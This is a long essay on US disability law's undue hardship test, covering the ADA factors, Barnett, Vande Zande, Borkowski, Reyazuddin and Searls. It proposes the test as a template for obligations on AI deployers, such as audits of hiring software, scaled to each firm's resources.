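# Undue hardship tests as a model for proportionate obligations on AI deployers

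## The undue hardship test and the AI rules it might inform

Undue hardship is the limit that United States disability law sets on an employer's duty to change a job, a workplace or a hiring process for a disabled person. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires employers to make such changes up to the point of "significant difficulty or expense", which courts judge against the employer's circumstances. A national bank may have to hire a sign-language interpreter where a twenty-person print shop could lawfully refuse.

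Lawmakers who write rules for organisations that use artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Suppose that a 12-person firm and a multinational both buy the same program for ranking job applicants. The program can misjudge an applicant at either firm, and an applicant who misses out on a job for that reason loses about as much in both cases. But the two firms differ greatly in what they can do about it. If an outside audit of the program's scores costs $30,000 a year, it would take 1.5% of the small firm's revenue of $2 million and 0.00015% of the multinational's $20 billion. Lawmakers could require the audit from both firms, from neither, or from the multinational alone. They could also write a rule whose requirements depend on the means of whoever has to meet them. Congress chose this last approach for disabled workers, and American courts have been applying it since the employment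 rules took effect in 1992.

The small firm in this example is not unusual. The U.S. Census Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Larger firms use AI more. The Bureau's October figures, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, were 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% for firms with 20 to 49. Still, roughly one in five of the smallest firms reported using AI in the same survey, as Poleg (2026) showed in *AI adoption by firm size*. Any rule about the use of AI will therefore apply to many organisations that employ no lawyer or engineer.

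### The duty to accommodate

Under Title I of the ADA, which covers employment, an employer discriminates if it turns a disabled person away or fails to make "reasonable accommodations" for a limitation it knows about. ILRU's *Employment*, a compilation of the statute and its regulations, reproduces this duty and its exception, which lets an employer refuse a change if it can "demonstrate" that the change would cause undue hardship to the running of its business. The word "demonstrate" puts the burden of proof on the employer.

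A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job, workplace or hiring process that lets a qualified disabled person do the work or compete for it. Congress defined most of the relevant terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2018), section 12111 of title 42. Under that section, a qualified individual can perform the essential functions of the job, with or without an accommodation. The section's examples of accommodations include accessible facilities, modified work schedules, reassignment to a vacant position, new or altered equipment, changes to examinations and training materials, and readers or interpreters.

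Many of these changes are small. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title I, gives examples in its *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002). The guidance predates a 2008 amendment that widened the definition of disability, but it remains a detailed account of the duty. A cashier whose lupus tires her asks for a stool. A deaf employee who has to telephone the public asks for a text telephone, so that a relay operator can speak for him. A cleaner with a psychiatric disability struggles when his company moves him to a different floor every month, and he proposes staying on one floor, changing every two months, or having a transition period before each move. The EEOC considers all these requests reasonable because they seem feasible and would let the person do the job.

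The process usually starts when the worker asks for a change, which they can do in plain English without mentioning the ADA. The employer and worker then discuss what the worker needs and what might meet that need. The duty therefore concerns one person and one specific change.

The duty to provide a reasonable accommodation does not require an employer to remove an essential function from a job, lower a production standard that it applies to everyone, or buy a worker the wheelchair or eyeglasses that he also needs at home. These limits apply equally to rich and poor employers, whereas undue hardship depends on who the employer is. The EEOC calls undue hardship the "only statutory limitation" on the duty.

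Hardship can be financial, but it also covers changes that would badly disrupt the business or alter its basic nature. Two of the EEOC's examples involve nearly the same request, to start work an hour later. The employer may refuse a crane operator because three colleagues cannot do their jobs until the crane is running, and the employer would have to find them other work or pay them to stand idle for an hour each morning. A computer programmer's employer could grant the request without significant disruption, because her team works together first thing in the morning only out of habit.

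An employer who refuses an accommodation on grounds of hardship must rely on the facts of the particular case. The EEOC does not accept generalised conclusions, customers' prejudices or colleagues' low morale as grounds. The worker's salary is also irrelevant, so whether a costly accommodation for a part-time clerk is a hardship depends on the employer's resources. If one accommodation would be a hardship but another would work without being one, the employer must provide the second.

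### The four groups of factors

How does a court tell whether a difficulty or expense is "significant"? Congress gave no figure. It listed factors instead, in four groups, at section 12111(10) of title 42:

1. The nature and cost of the accommodation.
2. The facility that would provide it: its overall financial resources, the number of people who work there, and the effect on its expenses, resources and operation.
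3. The whole organisation: its overall financial resources, its number of employees, and the number, type and location of its facilities.
4. The type of operation: the composition, structure and functions of the workforce, and the facility's geographic separateness from the organisation and its administrative or fiscal relationship to it.

The second and third groups of factors can support opposite conclusions. Suppose one shop in a chain of 400 has nine staff and needs a $6,000 door. The door looks expensive relative to that shop's takings but trivial relative to the chain's finances. Congress told courts to consider both. The fourth group bears on how to combine them, since a distant shop that keeps its own books has a different relationship to the chain's money than one that headquarters runs day to day. The statute assigns no weights to the factors, and it introduces them with the word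 "include", so a court may consider others.

The EEOC's regulation, which ILRU prints beside the statute, uses the same four groups of factors, with two changes. It counts *net* cost, after tax credits, deductions and outside funding. It also makes the effect on the facility's operation a separate fifth factor, including the effect on other employees' ability to do their duties.

So the same accommodation can be an undue hardship for one employer and not for another. The Maryland Department of Health's *Americans with Disabilities Act* gives the rule of thumb that a larger employer should expect to make accommodations that take more effort or expense than a smaller employer would. But size is not the only factor. The EEOC's interpretive appendix to its regulations, which the website Corada reproduces, says that an accommodation may be an undue hardship at an employer's temporary construction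 site but not at its permanent worksite.

### The fifteen-employee line

Title I covers a business only if it has 15 or more employees on each working day in at least 20 calendar weeks of the current or preceding year. For the first two years the threshold was 25. Congress also excluded the federal government, Indian tribes and tax-exempt private membership clubs, whatever their size.

The 12-person firm with the hiring program is therefore outside Title I of the ADA. It has no duty under that title to provide a ramp or an interpreter, so it does not have to show that either would be a hardship. A shop with 11 permanent staff that takes on six more for eight weeks before Christmas is also outside, because it has 15 or more employees for too few weeks. If the shop keeps the extra six through the summer, it becomes a covered employer for that year and the next, and its costs and resources become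 relevant to whether an accommodation is an undue hardship.

So the sliding scale applies only to firms above a size cutoff, which is a rule that starts or stops applying at a set number of employees or amount of revenue. Here the cutoff uses the number of employees to determine which firms have to answer a request at all. For firms above it, the factors determine how much each must do. The duty is worded the same for a business with 16 employees and one with 160,000, but it requires very different things of them in practice.

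### Deployers and developers

Applying this structure to AI requires care in deciding who would owe the duty. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities, while a developer builds the system. When a dental practice buys a program to sort applications for a receptionist's job, the software company is the developer and the practice is the deployer. The company knows what data went into the program and how well it did in tests, while the practice knows what the job involves and who applied, and decides whether to trust the ranking.

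European and American lawmakers both distinguish developers from deployers, though the details differ somewhat. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" where Americans tend to write "developer". Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to the European Commission, an employer does not become the provider of a model already on the European market by giving its staff licences to use it, and does not have to check the model's compliance.

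The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the terms "deployer" and "developer". The governor signed it in May to replace a 2024 law, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The bill defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who deploys a system that materially influences certain decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. A company that writes its own hiring program and never offers it to anyone else is only a deployer in Colorado. In the EU it would be both a provider and a deployer, because a company that puts a system into service for its own use under its own name counts as a provider.

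The vocabulary is less settled in policy writing. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) reserve "application deployers" for companies that turn models into products, such as the makers of hiring tools and chatbots. They class a bank that uses a bought tool to help decide on loans as an "end user", and the dental practice would be one too. In the European and Colorado sense, the practice is a deployer. That sense fits the comparison with disability law because the practice, like an employer under the ADA, is the one dealing with the person whom the decision affects.

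### Ways of setting what a deployer owes

A *resource-scaled duty* is a legal duty that requires more of those with more resources, and undue hardship is the main example. With the hiring program, a regulator or court would ask what the audit costs each firm and what each firm can afford, and might require the multinational to do the audit and the 12-person firm to do something cheaper. Drafters can also give such a duty a floor, meaning measures that everyone must take regardless of what they can afford.

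*Fixed thresholds* switch obligations on or off at a number. The ADA's employment rules, for example, apply only to employers with at least fifteen employees. A compute threshold instead counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider but none for a firm that merely uses it.

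*Risk tiers* sort uses of AI into legal categories and attach a fixed list of obligations to each. The EU's AI Act has four: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that need some transparency (such as chatbots), and everything else, for which the Act prescribes nothing. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is software that scores and ranks job applicants to determine who gets an interview. Such a system is in the same tier whether the firm has 12 employees or 120,000.

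## Deciding who must prove what

The ADA makes the employer prove undue hardship, but in a lawsuit over a refused accommodation, the worker must first show that the accommodation seems reasonable on its face. The U.S. Supreme Court set this order of proof in *US Airways, Inc. v. Barnett* (2002).

Robert Barnett handled cargo for US Airways until he injured his back in 1990 and used his seniority to move to a lighter job in the mailroom. The airline periodically opened that job to bids, and employees with more seniority had priority. In 1992 Barnett learned that at least two colleagues senior to him planned to bid, and he asked the airline for an exception so he could keep the job. It let him stay for five months while it considered the request, then refused, and he lost his job.

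The trial judge granted the airline summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial that a judge can make when the parties do not dispute any fact that matters. In the judge's view, an exception to the seniority rules would have been an undue hardship for the company and for its other employees. A federal appeals court disagreed and called for a closer look at the facts. The Supreme Court then set out two steps:

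1. The worker shows that the accommodation "seems reasonable on its face", meaning ordinarily, or in the run of cases.
2. The employer shows special circumstances, usually particular to the case, that make the accommodation an undue hardship.

Suppose a deaf accountant asks for an interpreter at weekly staff meetings. At the first step she can point out that Congress listed interpreters among its examples of accommodations and that other employers provide them. She does not need to know anything about her employer's finances. If she succeeds, the employer must then present evidence about its own situation, such as its budget, the interpreter's fees and any outside funding it could get.

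The Court in *Barnett* rejected both parties' simpler readings. Barnett argued that an accommodation is reasonable if it meets the worker's needs, so that every objection about cost or disruption would fall under undue hardship, where the employer has the burden of proof. But an accommodation can meet those needs and still be unreasonable, for instance because of its effect on colleagues. US Airways argued that no accommodation that breaks a seniority system could be reasonable.

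Barnett's request conflicted with his employer's seniority system. Seniority systems lead employees to expect job security and a predictable path to better jobs, and the majority thought that making employers justify these systems case by case might undermine those expectations. So a conflict with seniority rules ordinarily makes a request unreasonable. The worker can still win by showing, for example, that the employer changes the rules fairly often or that the rules already allow so many exceptions that one more would hardly matter. The Court sent the case back so that both sides could argue it under this rule.

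The employer's resources matter only at the second step, so the airline's wealth had no bearing here. A small regional carrier with the same seniority rules would have had the same defence.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2002) described the first step as a general inquiry into reasonableness and the second as a specific inquiry into hardship. She thought the Court had muddled them by letting a worker prove special circumstances at the general step. She would have asked instead whether the seniority rules were legally enforceable, and the airline's own personnel guide stated that they were not. Despite these misgivings, she joined the majority because otherwise no rule would have had five votes. The National Council on Disability's *Reasonable Accommodation After Barnett*, a 2003 brief from a federal advisory agency, criticised the decision for requiring workers to meet a separate burden before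 the employer has to prove anything.

### Posner and the kitchenette sink

Appeals courts had disagreed for the previous decade about the order of proof and about what "reasonable" and "undue" require a court to compare. An accommodation's cost can be large relative to its benefit but small relative to the employer's means, or the reverse.

Lori Vande Zande did clerical work for the housing division of Wisconsin's state government. A tumour of the spinal cord had paralysed her from the waist down, and pressure ulcers sometimes kept her at home for weeks. The state had already made several changes for her, including a ramp, altered bathrooms and adjustable furniture, according to Quimbee's case summary *Vande Zande v. State of Wisconsin Department of Administration*, but it refused two other requests.

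One of Vande Zande's requests concerned the kitchenettes in a new office building, where the plans put the sinks 36 inches from the floor. She used a wheelchair and wanted them at 34 inches. The National Association of Realtors' *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin Dep't of Administration* reports that lowering the sink and counter would have cost $150 on her floor and $2,000 for the whole building. Her other request was for a desktop computer, so that she could work full time at home during eight weeks of ulcers. Her supervisor refused. She worked at home anyway for all but 16.5 hours, had to cover those hours with sick leave, and wanted that leave restored.

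Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of applying economics to law, wrote the Seventh Circuit's 1995 opinion, which ruled against her on both points. Sunstein (2007), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis without Analyzing Costs or Benefits*, traces Posner's reading of "reasonable" to negligence law, where courts consider both the costs and the benefits of taking care. On this reading, the worker must show that the accommodation would work and that its benefit is "proportional to costs". The employer can then show that, on closer examination, the cost is excessive in relation either to the benefit or to its own "financial survival or health". Posner would accept a cost slightly above the benefit, but not a disproportionate one.

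This gives the employer two separate grounds for refusing, one of which is open even to a rich employer. Wisconsin needed that one because, as Sunstein observes, a state could hardly claim that $150 was an undue hardship. Posner noted that Vande Zande could reach the sink in the bathroom on her floor. He held that an employer need not spend "even modest amounts of money" to give disabled and other workers identical conditions. He also thought that most jobs needed teamwork under supervision and that the productivity of people working at home "inevitably would be greatly reduced".

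Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago and a friend of Posner's, accepted that the test was a plausible reading of the statute. But he complained that Posner had announced a comparison of costs with benefits without seriously estimating either. Vande Zande had objected that having to wash out her coffee cup in the bathroom marked her as different and inferior. Posner assumed for the sake of argument that such harms counted, but gave no reason for valuing them at less than $150. Sunstein thought they were worth at least that much, though he would have sided with Posner if the bill had been $10,000. On home working, Posner had no evidence about Vande Zande's own productivity, and she had fallen only 16.5 hours short over eight weeks, about 5% of her time at 40 hours a week. Sunstein was less sure that Posner had reached the wrong result here.

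Sunstein's criticism of the sink ruling seems right, but even a more careful judge would have had trouble putting a figure on the benefit of a lower sink. The judge could ask what Vande Zande would pay for one, but her answer would depend on how much money she has, and the question is odd when the employer will pay. Asking how much she would accept to go without it would probably give a much higher figure. Sunstein doubted that either answer would fully measure how stigma affects a person's welfare.

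He still saw value in the exercise. An employer who finds a request absurd has to say what it would cost, and that may be $150. Without figures, though, a judge who weighs costs and benefits is likely to rely on a hunch about how offices normally work, and disability law exists partly because such hunches are often wrong.

### Calabresi and the classroom aide

Seven months after Posner's decision, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different approach to proof. Kathleen Borkowski had suffered a serious head injury in a road accident in 1972 and still had trouble with memory, concentration and doing several things at once. In 1987 a school district hired her to teach library skills at two elementary schools. During an unannounced visit in her third year, a principal saw pupils talking, yelling and whistling without Borkowski correcting them. The district denied her tenure. She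 conceded that she could not meet its expectations unaided, but argued that she could do the job if a teacher's aide helped her keep order.

She sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Courts apply the ADA's employment standards to employment claims under that section. Her case depended on the distinction between two burdens. A party with the *burden of production* must present enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding. A party with the *burden of persuasion* must convince the judge or jury, and loses if they remain undecided.

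The appeals courts had allocated these burdens in different ways. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit made the worker persuade the court that an accommodation was reasonable for typical employers, and left the employer to prove hardships of its own. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits placed the burden of persuasion on the employer for both issues. Calabresi (1995), in *Borkowski v. Valley Central School District*, took what he called "a middle course":

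- The worker must persuade the court that, with an accommodation, she could perform the essential functions of the job.
- On whether that accommodation is reasonable, she has only a burden of production. She can meet it by suggesting a plausible accommodation whose costs do not, on their face, clearly exceed its benefits.
- The employer must then persuade the court that the accommodation is unreasonable or an undue hardship, which Calabresi thought came to the same thing in practice.

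Calabresi had two objections to the D.C. Circuit's rule. He read a House report on the ADA as evidence that Congress expected some employers to make accommodations that would be unreasonable for most of their industry. Under the D.C. rule, a worker seeking such an accommodation would lose before the court looked at the particular employer. He also thought the rule was hard on workers, because employers know far more about both their own organisations and the industry. He objected to the Fifth and Ninth Circuits' approach because it in effect made employers prove that the worker was not qualified.

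His point about unusually capable employers partly applies to *Barnett* too. The Supreme Court borrowed the phrase "in the run of cases" from the D.C. Circuit. If a court applies the phrase strictly, an accommodation that only a very rich employer could afford may fail at the first step, even when the defendant is one. But the Court asked only that the accommodation *seem* reasonable, which is closer to Calabresi's light burden than to the D.C. Circuit's heavy one.

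The school district lost its summary judgment because it had offered no evidence about the price of an aide, its own budget or its organisation. It had argued that providing an aide was an undue hardship whatever the facts, but Calabresi pointed out that the regulations contemplated aides for disabled teachers. He sent the case back without deciding whether Borkowski should have one. The district could still try to show that an aide would cost too much for its benefit, or would strain school budgets. It could also argue that an aide would do an essential part of Borkowski's job for her rather than help her to teach.

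### Comparing cost with benefit or with means

Calabresi agreed with Posner that the benefit of an accommodation matters. He called "undue" a relational term, meaning that whether a hardship is undue depends on what others gain as well as what the employer pays. The employer therefore had to weigh costs against benefits, considering the listed factors, including the size of its budget. Calabresi expected "common-sense" balancing, not "complex economic formulae". He also made clear that an accommodation may be required even if the employer gains less from it than it spends, so the employer cannot refuse merely because a non-disabled worker would be cheaper.

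Chief Judge Jon Newman, who joined Calabresi's opinion, doubted that trial judges would do even that much analysis. He expected them to let a claim through unless the accommodation looked absurdly expensive, and he did not want them to conduct "a graduate seminar in efficient-market economics". He also questioned Posner's premise that Congress had expected the ADA to save money overall. Government bears much of the cost when disabled people cannot find work, while employers bear the cost of accommodation. Congress might have wanted disabled people to have jobs even if employers spent more than the public saved.

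The EEOC rejects weighing an accommodation's cost against its benefit. In its answer to Question 45 of its guidance, which Corada's *Enforcement Guidance* reproduces, it says that only the employer's resources count towards undue hardship, even if the worker is temporary. It relies partly on the statutory definition, which does not mention benefit, and also cites a 1990 vote in the House of Representatives against an amendment that would have presumed undue hardship whenever an accommodation cost more than 10% of the worker's salary. The agency acknowledges that some courts, including Posner's, have weighed costs against benefits anyway.

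The argument from the definition is not conclusive, because the statute's list of factors is open-ended. The vote is weaker evidence, because a worker's salary is a poor measure of what an accommodation is worth to her, and a representative could have opposed the 10% rule while being willing to let courts weigh benefits in some other way. In any case, courts do not have to follow the EEOC's guidance. Sunstein found that an approach like Posner's had come to dominate in the lower courts by 2007, and the Supreme Court had not ruled explicitly on the question.

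An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A wheelchair user needs a stairlift that costs $40,000 after tax credits, and using it is worth $10,000 a year to her and others. The total benefit is $60,000 if she has a permanent post and expects to stay for six years, but $10,000 if she has a one-year contract. Her employer might be a bank with revenue of $8 billion, for which the lift costs 0.0005% of a year's revenue. Or it might be an 18-person bookkeeping firm with revenue of $1.6 million and a profit of $50,000. The lift would cost the firm 2.5% of revenue and 80% of profit, which counts as a significant expense in this example.

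| Employer | Length of stay | Cost compared with benefit | Cost compared with the employer's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Six years | Must provide | Must provide |
| Bank | One year | May refuse | Must provide |
| Bookkeeping firm | Six years | Must provide | May refuse |
| Bookkeeping firm | One year | May refuse | May refuse |

The two comparisons give opposite answers for the bank with the temporary worker and for the small firm with the permanent one. On the EEOC's view, the bank must buy the lift for either worker, since a short contract does not change what the bank can afford, and the small firm never has to. Under Posner's test, either comparison can excuse the employer, so only the bank with the permanent worker has to pay. Calabresi's approach is harder to predict because a court would consider the benefit and the budget together, and it might well expect the small firm to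 buy the lift, despite its budget, for someone who will stay six years.

The hiring-program audit described earlier raises the same problem. A firm's ability to pay for the audit depends on its revenue, but the audit's benefit depends on how many applicants the program ranks and how often it gets them wrong. A 12-person recruitment agency that screens 50,000 people a year would have a strong excuse if a court considered only its means, but a weak one if the court considered the benefit.

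Comparing cost with a firm's means has another difficulty, which Calabresi raised in a footnote and left open. A firm may be short of money because its managers run it badly. If the law excuses such a firm, it in effect subsidises inefficient firms at the expense of competitors that have to pay for accommodations.

### Who holds the records

A worker who wants a stairlift can get a quotation for one, but she is much less likely to know her department's budget, how much the company made last year, or whether it could claim a tax credit. Her employer has this information on file. It also knows things that aren't in the accounts, such as which colleagues would have to cover for her and what happened the last time someone asked for something similar.

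In Borkowski's case, nobody had told the court what an aide would cost or what the district could afford. Because the district had the burden of persuasion on hardship, the missing information counted against it, and the case went on. If Borkowski had had to prove that the district could afford an aide, the missing information would have counted against her, and the district would have had a strong reason to withhold its financial records. A worker can force an employer to disclose records during a lawsuit, but that takes time and legal help, and she may need an answer before she loses her job.

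The burden of proof also settles cases in which both sides produce figures and neither is convincing, as often happens with forecasts. If a school says that an aide would mean larger classes elsewhere, the teacher says it would not, and the jury doesn't know whom to believe, the school loses.

Newman would have preferred the D.C. Circuit's rule if precedent had allowed it. Under that rule, the worker must persuade the court about typical employers, and the employer must persuade it about its own situation. This assumes that a worker can find out what is typical, and Calabresi thought that employers had better information about that too.

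A company that uses an AI system also knows more about its budget and its use of the system than the people affected by it do, which is relevant to who should carry the burden of proof under an AI duty. Even when the employer carries the burden, the parties can disagree about which figures count. They did so in two later cases, *Reyazuddin* and *Searls*, where the cost of an accommodation looked far smaller against the employer's overall budget than against a departmental one.

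## Measuring cost against a firm's resources

A simple way to compare such cases is by *cost share*, the net yearly cost of a measure divided by the yearly budget or revenue of the organisation that must pay for it. The hiring-program audit described earlier has a cost share of 1.5% at the small firm and 0.00015% at the multinational. The parties argue about the figures that go into this calculation, so a court has to decide which costs count, whose resources count, what evidence it will accept, and what to do when several workers at one employer each ask for an accommodation.

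### Which costs count

Porter (2018), in *Cumulative Hardship*, traces the EEOC's rule that only net cost counts to a House committee report on the ADA. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *ADA—Defenses—Undue Hardship*, which judges in the western states may use, also refers to "net cost" and to the "financial realities of the particular defendant".

Suppose that screen-reading equipment for a blind employee costs $12,000, a state agency pays $5,000 of this, and a tax credit covers another $3,000. The employer's net cost is $4,000. For a firm with yearly revenue of $2 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 0.6% at full price. If the equipment lasts four years, the net cost is $1,000 a year, or 0.05% of yearly revenue. An interpreter's fees recur every year, so spreading them over several years does not lower the yearly cost.

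Outside help sometimes reduces the cost of an accommodation to nothing. *If Free Help Was Available and You Turned It Down* (The Employer Handbook, 2026) describes the case of a blind customer care worker at a beverage company who asked for screen-reading software. According to the EEOC, the company tried two products, decided they were incompatible with its systems, turned down a state agency's offer of free help, and dismissed him. The company settled for $270,000, so no judge ruled on whether refusing free help defeats a hardship defence. But an employer that refuses it will find it hard to argue that it could not afford the accommodation.

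The House report also said courts should consider how many employees would benefit from an accommodation, now and in future. A $10,000 door opener installed for one wheelchair user costs $2,000 per employee if five employees come to rely on it. The benefit is therefore relevant, at least where several people share an accommodation. This is in slight tension with the EEOC's view that only the employer's resources matter.

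### The call centre in Montgomery County

The dispute over Yasmin Reyazuddin's job raised many of the questions a court can face in measuring cost. Judge Diaz (2015) set out the facts in *Reyazuddin v. Montgomery County, Maryland*, writing for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states.

In 2008 Montgomery County decided to merge the telephone lines of 38 offices and departments into one call centre that residents could reach by dialling 311. The next January it chose Oracle's Siebel software to run the centre. Siebel's standard mode works with screen readers, which convert on-screen text into speech or Braille. Its "high-interactivity" mode does not, but it has a toolbar for handling calls, pop-up scripts for staff to read out, and a feature for emailing callers. The county's licence covered both modes, and staff could have used different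 modes, but the county set up the high-interactivity mode for everyone. It first asked Oracle about access for blind staff in November 2009, more than eleven months after buying the licence.

Reyazuddin, who is blind, had worked for the county's health department since 2002, most recently answering residents' questions by telephone with a screen reader. The county moved the four sighted people who did the same job to the new centre, but not her. She kept her salary and grade, but her managers struggled to find work for her. By her account, her only regular task, referring people to a food bank, eventually took about an hour a day. In October 2010 an official told her she would not be moving, because making the software accessible would cost too much.

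Oracle estimated that the standard mode would cost $200,000 without the three extra features. A subcontractor first quoted $222,075 for the same mode, but had raised its figure to $399,270 by April 2011. After Reyazuddin sued, her expert proposed replacing the inaccessible toolbar with a custom add-on. The expert had seen the add-on working at another call centre and priced the cheapest version at $129,600. The county's expert estimated that this version would cost $648,000, five times as much.

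The judge ruled for the county without a trial. She rejected the $129,600 estimate because it left out maintenance, and she thought the changes might cause downtime that callers would notice. She also relied on the county's "meager" budget for accommodations, under which an employee's department paid the first $500 and a $15,000 county budget line covered the rest.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision in June 2015. Qualified experts for the two sides had disagreed, and a judge should leave that kind of disagreement for trial. The trial judge had also looked almost entirely at the price. She had not mentioned the centre's 49 staff or the $10 million the county estimated it had saved by merging its lines. She also had not considered that the county already had Siebel specialists available, including a consultant who testified that he was "not too busy". Her worry about callers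 was speculation, and Reyazuddin had offered evidence against it.

Diaz held that the county's overall budget of $3.73 billion and the call centre's budget of about $4 million were both relevant, but that the $15,000 accommodation line was not. If an employer could rely on its own accommodation budget, it could set that budget at zero and never have to accommodate anyone.

A jury found for Reyazuddin in February 2016. It rejected the hardship defence but awarded her no damages for distress, according to Danielsen (2016), *Victory in the Yasmin Reyazuddin Case*, published by the National Federation of the Blind, which had supported her lawsuit. Evidence at trial indicated that modifying the software would cost between $125,000 and $190,000, much closer to her expert's figure than to the county's.

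The subcontractor's quote rose by 80% in under a year and a half, while the software was already in use. An employer that buys software before asking about accessibility can therefore raise the cost it later claims as a hardship. The Fourth Circuit did not address this problem, and the statutory factors do not mention avoidable costs. Anyone drafting a similar duty for AI would have to address it, because a deployer that buys a hiring program without asking whether outsiders can audit it may face a similar avoidable cost.

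### The interpreter at Johns Hopkins

Seven months after the Fourth Circuit's ruling, a trial judge in Maryland applied it to a hospital. Lauren Searls, who is deaf, trained as a nurse at Johns Hopkins and did two placements on a hospital unit called Halsted 8, where the nursing school provided her with a full-time sign-language interpreter. The unit's manager encouraged her to apply for a job there and in August 2012 offered her one, at a salary of about $59,500. Searls accepted and asked for an interpreter.

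The hospital's accessibility consultant found that interpreters who knew medical terms earned between $40,000 and $60,000 a year. She assumed Searls would need two at all times and estimated the total at $240,000. The estimate dropped to $120,000 after Searls explained that she wanted only one. By then the unit's manager and her superiors had already decided to refuse. A nursing director, Karen Davis, wrote that the unit had not budgeted for interpreters, that it would have to lay off four nurses to pay for them, and that "our threshold is zero for interpreter costs". The hospital withdrew the job offer.

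In *Searls v. Johns Hopkins Hospital* (2016), Judge Catherine Blake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for Searls on liability without a trial. The hospital's argument on cost covered only the unit and its Department of Medicine. It did not explain how $120,000 for an interpreter could be a hardship for an organisation with an operating budget of $1.7 billion. By the hearing, the hospital was predicting two lay-offs instead of four, and Blake observed that even these would be necessary only if it had budgeted nothing for accommodations, which Diaz had described as a logical extreme. The hospital's lawyers also could not explain why one interpreter would cost $120,000 when the hospital had found salaries of half that or less.

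The hospital and Searls settled a few months later. The table shows how much the choice of budget affects the cost share in the two cases.

| Case and source of the estimate | Cost | Share of unit's budget | Share of department's budget | Share of whole employer's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyazuddin: her expert | $129,600 | 3.2% of $4 million | – | 0.003% of $3.73 billion |
| Reyazuddin: the county's expert | $648,000 | 16.2% of $4 million | – | 0.017% of $3.73 billion |
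| Reyazuddin: evidence at trial | $125,000 to $190,000 | 3.1% to 4.8% of $4 million | – | 0.003% to 0.005% of $3.73 billion |
| Searls: the hospital's figure | $120,000 | 3.5% of $3.4 million | 0.14% of $88 million | 0.007% of $1.7 billion |

The county's costs were mostly for a single project, whereas the hospital would have paid its interpreter every year. Spread over five years, even the $648,000 estimate comes to $129,600 a year, or 3.2% of the call centre's budget, though maintenance would add to that.

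The experts' cost estimates in Reyazuddin's case differed by a factor of five, but using the county's budget instead of the call centre's reduces the cost share by a factor of more than 900. In Searls's case, using the hospital's budget instead of the unit's reduces it by a factor of 500. For a large employer, the choice of budget therefore matters far more than the accuracy of the estimate.

### Whose resources count

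Courts looked beyond the unit long before these cases. Pollak (1983), in *Nelson v. Thornburgh*, ruled for three blind employees of Pennsylvania's welfare department, who assessed benefit claims and had been paying for their own readers to help with the paperwork. Porter reports that each needed a reader for at most four hours a day, and that half a clerk's salary was $6,638 a year. For all three, that comes to about $20,000, or 0.007% of the department's $300 million administrative budget, the same share as the cost of Searls's interpreter. Schuchman, in *The Holy and the Handicapped*, puts the cost of the accommodations at $18,000 to $34,000 and contrasts them with the much lighter duty to accommodate religion. His highest figure is 0.011% of the budget.

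Employers object that organisations do not spend money this way. Frank Morris, a lawyer who advises employers, argued in Bloomberg Law's *Job Accommodations Usually Cheap, but Cost Limits Untested* (2016) that companies and non-profits plan by business unit and could not make a business plan without attributing costs to those units. In his view, Congress did not intend courts to fixate on an organisation's overall operations. He also thought Blake had given too little weight to the interpreter's cost, which would be twice the nurse's salary every year she stayed.

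The statute's history gives Morris some support. Crespi (1990), in *Efficiency Rejected*, compared the Senate's original bill with the final Act and found that the main change to the hardship factors was a greater emphasis on the particular facility. The Senate committee had also warned that an employer's size should not cancel out the other factors.

Peggy Mastroianni, then the EEOC's legal counsel, replied that the test may require courts to look at the resources of the entire organisation. She said the two Maryland rulings showed that courts would not simply defer to a company's decision about what to spend on accommodation. She also repeated the EEOC's position that the worker's salary is irrelevant.

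I think Mastroianni has the stronger argument, though Morris is right that a unit's finances are relevant, as Diaz and Blake both said. Their importance depends on what they are evidence of. According to Porter, Congress wanted courts to distinguish a facility's costs from the whole organisation's partly because it feared that a company might close a marginal site instead of paying for an accommodation there. That is a good reason to examine the finances of a struggling factory in a small town, but a much weaker reason to examine those of a hospital ward whose budget the hospital sets each year.

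An employer that plans by unit can still pay for accommodations from a central fund. When the estimate for Searls's interpreters arrived, the manager of Halsted 8 complained to her director that the hospital expected the department to pay, and asked, "Why isn't the hospital responsible?" A manager who would lose 3.5% of her budget has a strong reason to refuse a request that would barely affect the hospital's overall budget. A central fund would remove that reason and leave every unit's business plan intact.

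The same problem would be more serious for an AI duty. A multinational might run its hiring program through a subsidiary with 50 employees, separate accounts and a small budget. If a regulator looked only at the subsidiary, the group could reduce its obligations by choosing where to put the program. The ADA's fourth group of factors, which covers the fiscal and administrative relationship between a facility and its parent, at least directs a court to consider who controls the money.

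### What evidence a court accepts

A plausible defence can still fail if the employer brings too little evidence. Werner, a trucking company, refused to hire a deaf driver, and the EEOC sued on his behalf. Werner required drivers with less than six months' experience to spend time on the road with a trainer, who gave spoken instructions and corrections. It argued that accommodating the driver would fundamentally alter this training. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Werner's only evidence was a bare assertion that non-verbal communication would prevent "instantaneous" instruction on safety. The company offered no evidence about the expense of accommodating him.

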